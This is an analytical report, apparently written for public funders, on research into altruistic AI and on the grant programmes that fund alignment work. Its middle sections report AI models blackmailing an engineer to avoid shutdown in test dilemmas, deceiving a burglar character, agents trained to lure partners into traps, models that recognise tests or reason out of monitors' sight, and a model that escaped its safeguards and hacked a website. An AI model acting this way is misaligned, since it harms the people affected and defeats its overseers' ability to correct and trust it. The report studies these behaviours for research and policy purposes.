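They also combined the differences into a single direction and pushed the model's activity along it. In the trust game, an investor hands money to a partner who may return some of it. The model, playing the investor, normally handed over 16.4% of its money, compared with 43.2% when pushed in the generous direction and 2.8% when pushed the other way. The same push barely changed its answers to three numerical puzzles, so the push was not just making the model produce larger numbers.

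This is better evidence than a score because a supplier would find it harder to fake. But investing in a partner can be selfish if the investor expects to get more back, so the result does not establish that the direction represents concern for others. Of the features that Zhang and colleagues could link to a strategy, about two-thirds related to self-interest, with words such as "zero" and "minimal", and the rest to fairness, with words such as "split" and "equal". The push can also reduce generosity, so if a public body released an altruistic model for anyone to download, a user with modest skills could make it less generous.

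### More choices for others

A weight on others' payoffs is useful only if the system knows what those payoffs are. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, tried to do without that knowledge. People with more options are usually more likely to get what they want, whatever it is, so the researchers trained a helper to increase the options of another agent, the leader, without telling the helper what the leader wanted.

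They measured options in three ways. "Discrete choice" is the number of situations the leader could be in after n steps. "Entropic choice" also takes account of how likely each situation is:

H = −Σ P(s) × log P(s)

Here P(s) is the probability that the leader ends up in situation s, and the sum covers all situations. H is zero if only one situation is possible and largest when many are equally likely. "Immediate choice" applies the same formula to the leader's next move alone, which is much quicker to compute. The helper's reward is the leader's choice now plus its choice at later steps, with later steps counting for less.

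In the simplest experiment, the leader wanted an apple behind a door, and the door stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. Helpers that looked far enough ahead learned to stand there. In a harder game, two agents had to approach an apple from different sides to pick it. With a cooperative partner, the leader earned 94.3% on a normalised scale of reward and had 55.3% of the maximum immediate choice. With a partner that moved at random, those figures were 4.0% and 19.1%. A helper trained only to increase the leader's choice did about as well as one that received the same reward as the leader. In a game of tag, three such helpers protected the leader from pursuers better than helpers that shared its reward.

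The definition goes wrong when somebody has to give up choices to get what they want. In one layout, the apple was in a dead end that the leader could reach without help. With some settings, a helper that looked only a short way ahead blocked the entrance, because a dead end offers few choices. A careers adviser with the same fault would discourage students from going to medical school, because training as a surgeon rules out most other jobs. Franzmeyer and colleagues avoided the fault by making the helper look further ahead, but a funder would not know in advance how far ahead it needs to look.

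A helper scored on immediate choice could also raise its score by making the leader indecisive. If the leader is equally likely to make any of four moves, H is 2 bits. If it makes one move 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, H is about 0.24 bits. The leader has the same four moves in both cases, and H is lower in the second only because the leader has a clear preference.

The helpers' behaviour was prosocial, but they also gave up nothing for it, because they had no task of their own except staying inside the playing area in the game of tag. They served one leader, and the pursuers' choices did not count. An agent trained this way to help the mill's manager would probably switch off the filter, because €2 million would give her many options.

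### Kindness as a reward

Hewson (2024), in *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines*, would build concern for others into the reward a model receives in training. Kindness here means choosing the action that maximises another person's expected reward:

choose the action aⱼ that maximises E[Rᵢ(aᵢ | sᵢ)]

The model is j and the other person is i. Rᵢ is the other person's reward, which depends on what that person does next (aᵢ) in the situation the model's action has created (sᵢ). E is the expected value. No one can look up a person's reward function, so Hewson has the model use itself as a stand-in. The model writes a reply in a conversation, swaps the names of the two speakers, and writes the answer the other person might give. The training process then scores that imagined answer and adjusts the model as if the score were its own.

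Hewson proposes the procedure without an experiment, so a funder has no results to judge it by. The procedure also has an obvious loophole, because the model writes both sides of the conversation and can do well by flattering people and then imagining that they are delighted. Hewson admits that the model has to assume other people want what it wants, which "will be far from the truth".

Hewson also concedes that the method considers only the person in the conversation, even if that person asks for something unkind to somebody else. The mill manager would be pleased to hear that the filter was off, and the model would learn from her imagined thanks without considering the townspeople, who are not in the conversation.

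### Self-other overlap

People who perform extreme acts of altruism, such as giving a kidney to a stranger, show unusually similar brain activity when they are in distress and when they see others in distress. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, tried to produce a similar overlap in language models. They gave a model two nearly identical prompts. In one, the model wants to steal an object and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, a burglar called Bob wants to steal it and the model has to suggest a room to Bob. They recorded the model's internal activity at one layer for each prompt and computed the mean squared difference:

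loss = (1/n) × Σ (A_self − A_other)²

Each A is one of n activity values. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, so that it processes the prompt about Bob more like the prompt about itself.

In the test, the model and Bob both want the more expensive of two objects, and only the model knows which room each is in. Bob asks where the more expensive one is. If the model points him to the cheaper one, the researchers count the answer as deceptive. They trained each model five times and tested each version on 250 examples.

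| Model | Deceptive answers before training | When asked to be honest | After overlap training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion parameters | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

All fifteen training runs took only about 65 minutes on one graphics processor, and general ability fell only slightly in the two larger models and not at all in Mistral. The models could still distinguish themselves from Bob. When Bob had seen an object in a different place from where the model had seen it, Mistral and Gemma always correctly identified where Bob would think it was, and CalmeRys did so 95% of the time.

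The effect carried over unevenly to new stories. In a treasure hunt, the two larger models stopped deceiving, but Mistral still deceived in 99.7% of cases. In an escape room, Mistral's rate fell from 98.8% to 59.2%. A funder who had tested Mistral only on the burglar story would have badly underestimated how often it deceives in the other two.

The experiment measures honesty, which is not the same as altruism. A model can tell the truth without giving anything up, and a kind person might lie to a burglar. In this story, the model loses the object and Bob benefits if the model answers honestly, but the object's owner loses it either way, and neither the training nor the test gives the owner any weight. The formula also doesn't distinguish between ways of producing the overlap. A model could reduce the loss by treating Bob's interests as its own, or by assuming that Bob is just like itself,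 which is the mistake Hewson worries about.

Carauleanu and colleagues also used overlap to detect deception. They trained simple game-playing agents, some of which were rewarded for luring a partner into a trap. Averaged over at least 500 games, the amount of overlap distinguished the deceptive agents from the honest ones every time. Such a measure would be useful to an inspector because it would be hard to fake. But if a supplier trained a system to have high overlap, the measure would become much less informative, since the system would score well whether or not its behaviour had changed. A funder would do better to use overlap for either training or inspection, not both.

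### Whose payoffs count

Most of these tests involve two parties, so they reveal little about a system's scope of concern. Hewson's *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment* (2024) widens the definition of kindness to the rewards of "all known individuals", for all time. The model would add up their expected rewards, discounting later ones by a factor γ (gamma) for each step of delay. The sum would include the townspeople if the model knew about them. It would seem to leave out people not yet born, since nobody knows them. It would include a trout only if somebody decided that a trout has a reward function. Hewson thinks people should choose such an objective democratically.

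An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on that choice. An AI system has €12 million to spend along a river that crosses a border. The river affects 40,000 citizens of the country that is paying, 20,000 foreigners downstream, 40,000 people who will be born later, and 2 million trout. The system assumes that doubling the amount spent on an individual always does that individual the same amount of good, so it maximises

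Σ wᵢ × nᵢ × ln(xᵢ / nᵢ)

For each group i, nᵢ is the number of individuals, wᵢ is the weight of each individual, and xᵢ is the money the group receives. In the best division of the money, xᵢ is proportional to wᵢ × nᵢ. Each person within the system's scope has a weight of 1, each trout within it has a weight of 0.01, and any individual outside it has a weight of 0.

| Who counts | Citizens | Foreigners | Future people | Trout |
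|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens only | €12 million | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| Citizens and foreigners | €8 million | €4 million | €0 | €0 |
| All people, including future ones | €4.8 million | €2.4 million | €4.8 million | €0 |
| All people and trout | €4 million | €2 million | €4 million | €2 million |

All four systems give away everything they have, so they would score as equally generous in the ordinary dictator game. But the citizens' share falls by two-thirds from the top row to the bottom.

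The weights matter as much as the list of who is included. If a trout counted for 0.05 of a person instead of 0.01, the trout would receive €6 million and the citizens €2.4 million. A discount on the future would reduce the amount future people receive. If the system multiplied a person's weight by 0.97 for every year until that person is affected, someone affected in 50 years would have a weight of about 0.22. If all the future people in the third row had that weight, they would receive about €1.5 million instead of €4.8 million. An engineer might choose 0.97 because it makes the training run smoothly, without noticing that the choice also settles a moral question.

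A funder could test for scope by playing the dictator game with different recipients and varying how much each unit given is worth to them. A system that starts giving to a citizen when each unit is worth 1.25 to the recipient, but to a foreigner only when it is worth 5, has an α of 0.8 for citizens and 0.2 for foreigners. The agency could compare those figures with the ones it asked for. This test would miss a system that is fair to every recipient it is told about but doesn't look for anyone else who is affected. To test for that, the funder has to leave the affected people out of the instructions, as the mill's manager did, and see whether the system finds them.

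### Whether trained values carry over to new situations

Any test covers only a few situations, and the funder also cares how the system behaves in all the others. The best evidence on how well values carry over to new situations comes from Anthropic's attempts to stop its models from misbehaving. In earlier experiments, the company put models in fictional dilemmas where an AI could reach its goal by doing something plainly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, and some did. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of training this behavior out of Claude Sonnet 4.

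The researchers first generated dilemmas like those in the test, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI behaved well, and trained the model on them. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI also explained its ethical reasons in the transcripts, misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this material it fell to about 1%.

Conversations in which a person faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice worked equally well, though this set was only about one twenty-eighth the size of the largest set of dilemmas. The model trained on them also did better on a broad automated audit of its behaviour. Before training, Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the company's charter more closely, and when the researchers skipped that step, misbehaviour rose to 19%.

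Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the charter and on stories about AIs behaving admirably. This training reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefit of the charter documents lasted through a later round of training by trial and error.

These results suggest that a grant should pay for training that teaches reasons in varied settings, and that the funder should keep its tests secret. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved scores on that test but not on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained that way, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues experimented on models that had finished pretraining before Anthropic published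 the test, a precaution no funder could take with the dictator game because it was published long before these models were trained.

They also found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one of the dilemmas when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Companies that build products on a model often give it a new name and personality. If some of the good conduct depends on the character called Claude, a mill that renames its agent may lose part of what the government paid for. The funder should therefore test the finished product as well as the model underneath.

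Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out situations in which Claude would still do harm, and that they do not fully understand why some of their methods work. Their tests measured whether a model refrains from serious wrongdoing, so they would not detect a model that never blackmails anyone but says nothing about the town's water.

Seven months later, another Anthropic researcher was less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who also saw most of the obvious methods generalise poorly and a few less obvious ones generalise well. But Lindsey was writing about more capable models than they had tested, and a funder should probably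 assume that a trained disposition is narrow until tests in unfamiliar settings show otherwise.

Checking is also getting harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. An inspector who reads what the mill's agent wrote before adjusting the filter may find nothing about the town, even if the agent took the town into account. Methods that examine a model's internal activity therefore become more valuable, and a public funder could insist on the access these methods require.

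None of these experiments tests whether a drive to help outsiders, trained in one kind of work, appears in another. Zhang and colleagues' push carried over from the dictator game to other games, but all of them involved dividing or investing money. A more convincing trial would give the agent several hundred ordinary jobs in a simulated company. One job would be to cut costs at a mill on a river, and the instructions would not mention the town.

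## Research grants in Britain and the European Union

Two public funders in Europe have supported work related to altruistic AI, and both let experts choose the projects. Britain's Alignment Project funds research on making AI act as people intend. The European Innovation Council (EIC), which backs risky new technology for the EU, has funded VALAWAI, a project to build AI that reasons about moral values.

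### The aims of the Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million and a coalition of governments, charities and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, later partners brought the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. In February 2026 the institute announced the first grants, which average about £450,000 and went to 60 projects in eight countries. The project also offered researchers up to £5 million of computing, according to Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board for AI Security Institute’s Alignment* (2025).

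On the project's website, the AI Security Institute defines alignment as developing AI systems that "operate according to our goals, without unintended or harmful behaviours". "Our" could mean the operator or the whole public. At the mill, switching off the filter is deliberate and serves the manager's goals, so it counts as a failure only if someone decides that the town's extra €1 million makes it harmful.

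The research questions are narrower than the definition. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets out two: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger "our collective security", even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt them. These questions cover harm to strangers, since an out-of-control system might hurt them. An AI agent's attack on a power station would be well within scope, but a higher water bill in one town probably would not, and neither would most of the good deeds on Forethought's list.

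The institute divided its agenda by academic discipline so that economists or cognitive scientists could quickly find questions they recognised. The Alignment Project's staff said they had deliberately concentrated on areas they thought AI safety researchers underrated. They also accepted proposals outside the listed areas if these addressed either of the two questions.

### How the institute chose 60 projects

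Applicants first sent a form with at most 500 words on the problem they wanted to solve. More than 800 forms arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and research sponsors from the institute shortlisted 101 of them. Each shortlisted team then spent three or four weeks improving its proposal with a sponsor, who could suggest a sharper method or a more realistic budget.

A separate panel reviewed the full proposals, and a selection board made the decisions. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that sponsors could not sit on the final panel because they might favour the proposals they had helped to write. This precaution was sensible but came late in the process. Of roughly 740 unsuccessful applications, about 700 failed on the short form, before reaching the independent panel.

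A proposal had to meet five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability to deliver. "Actionable" research has tangible outputs and a plan for getting them used, with some attention to the needs of industry or regulators. None of the criteria covered who should benefit from a well-aligned system, or whose view of benefit it should follow.

Seven advisers guide the project's direction and research focus. Five are professors: Yoshua Bengio at Montréal, Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon, Shafi Goldwasser at Berkeley, Andrea Lincoln at Boston University and Marcelo Mattar at New York University. The other two are Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, and Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind. Their descriptions of the goal differ. Bengio and Mattar write of aligning AI with human values, which is broader than the institute's definition, while Lincoln and Goldwasser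 stress provable guarantees. A mathematician can prove only that a system has a precisely stated property, so a guarantee of altruism would have to start from one of the disputable definitions in the previous section.

### What the grants pay for

Eight of the projects show the range. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, is building a system called Scientist AI in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible. This is nearly the opposite of Forethought's proposal, because an AI with hardly any drives of its own would have no drive to help the town.

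The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying the rules and incentives around AI systems, including what a system should remember or forget about its users. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution. They hope to steer training away from simple, misaligned solutions and towards more complex, aligned ones. If this worked, it would help with the model that writes sympathetically about the town but still switches off the filter.

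Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more projects. Benjamin Van Roy is developing a mathematical model of how training can produce a catastrophically misaligned system, and John Duchi is leading a study of the data that agents need to reflect people's honest preferences. In Canada, Amii (2026), an AI research institute, reported grants of $165,000 each to Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang. Kong works on models that drift from their original purpose or learn to cheat, and Jiang studies failures so rare that ordinary testing misses them. In Germany, the ELLIS Institute (2026) won two years of funding to study whether models can detect when they are being tested.

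None of the eight tries to make AI help outsiders even when this leaves its user somewhat worse off, though one of the other fifty or so might. Duchi's study comes closest because it concerns what people want, but wanting something for oneself differs from wanting it for the town, and an agent could accurately reflect either preference.

Several of these projects would still be useful to a funder of altruistic AI. The ELLIS team is investigating whether agents recognise when they are being tested, and the trial with several hundred ordinary jobs would fail if the agent recognised the mill as the test. Jiang's methods would suit a disposition that is valuable partly because of rare events, such as a single phone call about a cult's DNA orders. A government that wanted AI to care about strangers would need much of this research to know that the system was doing what the government intended.

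### The missing second round

The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology promised a second round of grants for summer 2026 in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, applications were still closed by August and a similar programme was unlikely that year, although the institute expected to run other academic grant schemes.

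On 24 October the Treasury announced an extra £120 million for the institute, more than four times the Alignment Project's whole fund. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes the money as funding for testing new AI systems, research and technical standards. That description does not mention the Alignment Project or set aside a sum for outside researchers. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the Chancellor, John Healey, included the £120 million in the Budget that followed.

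The institute could spend some of the new funding on a new round of grants, but ministers justified the funding mostly on security grounds. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the plan to recent incidents, including one in which an OpenAI model got past its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website. Ministers worried about hacking will probably prioritise more testing over more research on civic virtue.

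In another part of the plan, on industry, the Treasury says it wants British firms to develop AI at home, "where we can make sure it is shaped by our values". It gives no method for deciding what those values are.

### VALAWAI and value-aware AI

Spain's national research council coordinates VALAWAI, short for value-aware AI, with an EU contribution of €3,926,432. The project's entry in CORDIS, the EU's public database of research, is titled *Value-aware AI for human moral decisions*. It defines a value-aware AI as one that can acquire and maintain a system of values, use them to judge whether an action is acceptable, and understand its users' values well enough to interpret what they are doing.

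The grant came from a 2021 call for "Pathfinder Challenges", in which researchers compete for money to work on a theme the EIC has chosen. This challenge was called "Awareness Inside", which probably explains why a project about ethics rests partly on a theory of consciousness. The winning projects form a portfolio and hold joint workshops. They have also held a conference session and an art-and-science gathering at the Venice Biennale.

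According to global neuronal workspace theory, the brain runs many specialised processes at once, and information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to all of them. VALAWAI's version, the Reflective Global Neuronal Workspace, is a software design. In a mill agent built this way, a component that noticed the town on a map of the river could broadcast that fact, and the components that plan cost cuts and judge actions could both use it.

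The researchers also want to measure how well the components work together. One of their tools is conditional mutual information, which is how much one thing tells you about another once you already know a third:

I(X; Y | Z) = H(X | Z) − H(X | Y, Z)

H is uncertainty, which Franzmeyer and colleagues also used to measure a leader's choices. Suppose X is a household robot's smoke alarm, Y is its speech component, and Z is a camera picture that both receive. If the picture leaves a 50% chance that the alarm has gone off, H(X | Z) is 1 bit. If the speech component's activity always reveals whether the alarm has gone off, the remaining uncertainty is zero and the measure is 1 bit. If the speech component ignores the alarm, the measure is 0. A high score means that information is reaching the parts that need it, but it doesn't show whether the robot uses the alarm to warn its owner or to frighten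 her.

### A contract-based model of moral decisions

For moral judgement, VALAWAI has a "contract-based" model, which focuses on whether an agent could justify its action to others. This resembles contractualism, a family of philosophical theories. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any set of principles that allowed it.

Contractualism can give a different answer from the formula that puts a weight on other people's payoffs. The mill's manager and the townspeople could each object to some principles, but nobody has much reason to reject one that lets the mill switch off the filter if it compensates the town. If compensation is impossible, a contractualist usually compares individuals' complaints instead of adding them up. Suppose that each of the town's 20,000 households would pay €50 more for water with the filter off, and that running it would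 cost the mill's owner €2 million. If one family owns the mill, the family has the largest single complaint. If a pension fund with a million members owns it, each member would lose €2, so each household has the larger complaint. An agent that maximised a weighted sum would act the same way in both cases, because the totals are the same.

The theory also limits the scope of concern. An agent can try to justify its actions to the householders and, with some imagination, to their grandchildren, but it is unclear what it would mean to justify them to an animal such as a trout.

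A system can be aware of people's values without being altruistic, just as a salesman can understand a customer's values and use them to make a sale. VALAWAI's researchers chose to study social robots partly because robots designed to be helpful could also manipulate people. The contractual model might make a value-aware system care about outsiders, provided that the "others" include people who are not its users.

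CORDIS describes the intended result as AI applications grounded in "universal, European and personal values". The description does not rank the three, and they can conflict. For example, a social media user may prize blunt speech while European institutions give more weight to dignity. If a mill manager's personal values put the mill first, the agent would need to be told whether a European value overrides them and who wrote that value down.

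### What VALAWAI has delivered

The researchers are applying their ideas to social media, social robots and medical decisions. CORDIS's *Value-Aware Artificial Intelligence* reports that by March 2025 they had defined the workspace model, built the first tools, agreed a common terminology and chosen their measures.

In the social media work, the researchers found that they could distinguish viewpoints on immigration more finely by the moral values people express. A platform could use this to show users opposing opinions from authors with a similar moral outlook, which might make people more willing to listen. For the robots, the team added vision to a conversational system and reported on six interactions with a Furhat, a robot head with an animated face. In medicine, the team is developing tools that assess how well a treatment decision, or a whole protocol, fits a stated set of values.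 The researchers say doctors do not usually reason about their everyday decisions this way.

These results are early, and six interactions can show little more than that a system runs. The experiments on the harm that existing AI does in these three settings were still being prepared in March 2025. In July 2026, the European Innovation Council's *VALAWAI* listed tasks for the project's final phase, including validating value-aware AI in real-world settings and finishing an open-source toolbox for other developers. The main question, whether a value-aware system treats people any better, was still open five years after the call.

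### How much the call decides

In both programmes, experts chose among proposals that researchers had written to fit a call. Lin, Kawakami and colleagues studied how much funders decide in such documents before anyone applies, in *Funding AI for Good* (2026). They collected 19 calls and 16 grant announcements on "AI for social good", worth about $410 million altogether, from 23 government agencies, foundations, non-profits and companies. In each document, they looked at what the funder treated as a social good, what results it expected and whom it invited to take part.

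Several documents presented AI as the answer before defining the problem. In one call, UNICEF sought data science or AI that would "benefit humanity" and gave the example of mapping schools and roads automatically from satellite images. It did not explain why such a map would help, or whom. The expected results were often technical products such as software. When funders asked applicants to involve the communities they hoped to help, they mostly wanted consultation late in the project, when those communities could comment on the work but no longer change its purpose. Some better calls defined the problem well and included benefits to the community in their measures of success.

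The sample is not representative, because all the documents are in English and most of the funders have their headquarters in the United States. Lin and colleagues analysed the documents' wording and did not track which funded projects succeeded. They also left out basic AI research, which would have excluded both the Alignment Project and VALAWAI, though their questions apply to both projects.

To win money from the Alignment Project, the team that wants to run the mill trial would have to present an agent's silence about the town as a safety or security risk. It could do so, because the institute said it was open to innovative topics relevant to AI safety. But every proposal had to meet the relevance criterion, and the team would be competing with people who study AI that attacks its own developers. Under "Awareness Inside", the team would have had to describe noticing the town as a form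 of awareness. Applicants to either programme had little reason to submit a straightforward proposal on altruism, and the selection boards could choose only from the proposals they received.

The wording of a funding call also determines what counts as a completed project. The Alignment Project accepts papers, code, simulations, experiments, services and prototypes. When an applicant asked how the results would be made accessible to the public, the institute cited its "actionability" criterion but gave no specific measures.

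Whoever writes the call for proposals therefore has much of the power. The institute's own staff wrote the Alignment Project's call, and they acknowledged that some parts of the agenda were more detailed than others largely because they and their collaborators had already worked on those parts. The EIC chose awareness as a theme before any work began on the funded project's moral philosophy.

### The case for expert control

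Under expert control, appointed specialists choose the aims or the projects. The best argument for it is that specialists are more competent to judge proposals. Deciding whether Silverstein and Ganguli's training method is likely to work at a useful scale requires years of study, and a randomly chosen group of residents could not do it in a weekend. Specialists can also improve a proposal, as the research sponsors did, and may notice that a promising idea has already failed elsewhere.

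This kind of competence is more useful for judging methods than aims. A professor of machine learning knows more than the townspeople about how to train an agent to notice them, but has no special authority on how much their water bills should matter.

The other argument is continuity. Research takes longer than most ministers stay in office, and a signed grant is hard to cancel because the minister has changed. Experts can protect a programme from changes in political taste only while money is already committed to it. The EIC's 2021 call was still funding VALAWAI in 2026. The Alignment Project is a weaker example, because its experts could select good projects but could not make the government open the second round it had promised.

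The main weakness is narrow membership. The Alignment Project drew applicants from 42 countries and many disciplines, and its advisers include a psychologist as well as computer scientists. But all seven advisers work in research or run a research organisation, and, leaving aside Google DeepMind's staff, six have posts at North American universities or companies. Neither the advisory board nor the published selection process has a place for people affected by AI that others build.

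Because the field is small, advisers and grant recipients also overlap. Bengio advises the Alignment Project, and one of its grants went to LawZero, which he founded. The institute said that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage, and advisers guide the project's direction, which is different from selecting grants. There is no sign that Bengio influenced the award, and LawZero may well have earned it, since few people have thought harder about the subject than Bengio. But outsiders have to trust that the award was fair, and stricter rules on conflicts of interest could reduce their reliance on trust.

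### When AI companies share the bill

OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the Alignment Project's fund, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also backers. The risk is that companies will steer public research towards what suits them.

OpenAI is unlikely to have shaped the aims of the first round. The AI Security Institute published its research questions in July 2025 and planned to make its funding decisions that November, but OpenAI's support became public in February 2026, on the day of the awards. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, however, were in the coalition from the start. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the institute, allows each funder to score applications by its own criteria, and the institute's *How to apply* warns that funders other than the government may set different grant terms.

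The terms of a grant matter because a method is a public good only if other people can use it. Researchers funded by the Alignment Project keep the intellectual property from their work, but the Alignment Project receives a free worldwide licence that it can pass on to others. Limits on publication depend on the funder and the project. Companies that apply may receive venture capital in exchange for shares, which could give an investor a reason to keep a result private.

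The US National Science Foundation (NSF) involved its corporate partner less. It and Amazon each paid about $10 million towards a three-year programme on fairness in AI. According to Brookings' *How the National Science Foundation is taking on fairness in AI*, Amazon had no role in choosing the grants, and researchers could decline its engineering help. None of the grantees Brookings contacted had concerns about the selection. Brookings, a think tank, disclosed that it receives donations from both the NSF and Amazon.

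The programme funded 21 projects in its first two years. In one, researchers asked members of the public what fairness should mean when an algorithm helps to decide who stays in jail before trial. Reasonable definitions of fairness conflict, as an example with invented numbers shows. Each group has 100 defendants, and the algorithm makes 20 mistakes in each.

| | Would reoffend | Would not reoffend | Wrongly released | Wrongly jailed | Correct decisions | Harmless defendants jailed |
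|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40 | 60 | 5 | 15 | 80% | 25% |
| Group B | 20 | 80 | 16 | 4 | 80% | 5% |

The algorithm is equally accurate for both groups, yet a harmless person in group A is five times as likely to go to jail. COMPAS, which American courts have used, had a similar pattern, with more of these errors for Black defendants. People in the survey slightly preferred equalising the rate of wrongful jailing to equalising accuracy. The study suggests a modest improvement to expert control, in which specialists set out the options and then ask other people which one they want.

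Amazon's money may also have helped get the research adopted. Brookings suggests that a company pays more attention to research it has helped to fund, and notes that Amazon had built one academic measure of fairness into its cloud service, where thousands of data scientists could use it. Amazon also stood to gain from the programme's stated hope of AI systems that people would readily accept, because a company that sells AI benefits from acceptance whether or not the systems deserve it. British ministers similarly present the Alignment Project as a way to build the trust that will get more people using AI.

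The NSF programme ended after its third year, and the agency planned to continue the work within its general computer science budget. Brookings warned that fairness research might lose its separate budget line and consolidated reporting, which would make it hard to tell whether the government was still funding it. The NSF's own share had been about $3.3 million a year, compared with $868 million for all AI in 2021.

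A company that has no part in selecting proposals can still influence which subjects get any funding. Companies have more reason to support research on AI that does what its operator intends than research on AI that helps outsiders. If governments start programmes where they can find a corporate partner, research on altruistic AI could get less funding without anyone rejecting a proposal.

One recent funding call is a partial exception. In June 2026 a British public agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, joined Google DeepMind and two charitable funders in offering up to $10 million for research on large numbers of AI agents that belong to different owners. In *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, the Cooperative AI Foundation expects market forces to deal with some of the resulting problems and aims the money at those they would miss.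 These problems are externalities much like the mill's effect on the town's water, yet an AI company is helping to pay for the research. Google has more at stake than the mill does, because its own agents will have to work among everybody else's.

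## The US military programme that aligns AI with chosen experts

The Alignment Project and VALAWAI pay researchers to pursue their own ideas within a theme. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious research for the US military, sets its contractors a more specific task. In 2022 it announced In the Moment, a programme to build AI that makes hard decisions as a trusted person would. The programme started with triage, in which medics decide whom to treat first. It has to measure people's moral priorities, give them to a model and check the result. A funder of altruistic AI would have to do the same, although altruism is not this programme's aim.

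### Decisions without a right answer

Developers usually test an AI system against answers that people agree on. Matt Turek, the programme's manager, said in DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) that this is impossible when trusted decision-makers disagree. A self-driving car can learn from traffic rules that don't change, but two experienced officers on the same battlefield may choose different tactics. Turek also rejected building one fixed set of values into military AI, because a commander's intentions change with the situation.

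He borrowed a solution from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about exactly where an organ ends, so researchers collect outlines from many experts and check whether a program's outline falls within their range. In the Moment would do the same with decisions.

DARPA hired separate teams for each part of the work and listed them in *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023). Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology measure people's priorities, Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research build the AI systems, and CACI runs the tests. A University of Maryland laboratory and the Institute for Defense Analyses handle policy and bring in experts on ethics and law to advise throughout.

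### Measuring a medic's priorities

The researchers describe a person by a few "key decision-maker attributes", stable tendencies that lead experts to choose differently. They measure these attributes with short triage scenarios that force a choice. For example, a medic may have to choose between treating several moderately injured people and treating one who is close to death. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) uses such a choice to measure how strongly someone prioritises the number of lives saved.

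The list of attributes has changed several times. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, define the four that the programme used later:

| Attribute | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Merit focus | How far someone prioritises patients by their moral responsibility for the situation |
| Affiliation focus | How far someone prioritises patients by their connection to the medic's own military unit |
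| Personal safety | How far someone prioritises their own safety when facing danger during triage |
| Search or stay | How far someone prioritises looking for more patients over treating the ones already found |

Three of these bear directly on altruism. Personal safety concerns how much risk a helper will accept, and affiliation focus concerns whose welfare counts for more. Search or stay concerns people the medic hasn't seen yet, much like the town that the mill manager's instructions left out. The programme measures where a medic stands on each attribute but does not rank the positions.

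### Setting the model to match

The first method used written instructions. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, wrote 62 triage scenarios and labelled the answers as high or low on one of six earlier attributes. They then gave language models a definition of an attribute and told them to decide as someone high or low on it would. To make the answers steadier, they sampled each model five times with the target instruction and five times with its opposite, counting the first five answers for the choices they picked and the other five against.

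With Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, the share of answers that matched the target rose from 49.4% to 83.0% for "high" targets and from 50.6% to 86.4% for "low" targets. Falcon 7B, a smaller model, hardly improved overall. The method doesn't retrain the model, so the same system can imitate different medics at different times.

*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how changing a model's value setting can change its decision. A car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief, and the thief's injuries are more serious. With no instruction about values, Mistral 7B, another small open model, chose to treat the thief first because of those injuries. When the researchers set it to a high level of "moral desert", an earlier attribute close to merit focus, it chose the other person and cited that person's greater "moral merit".

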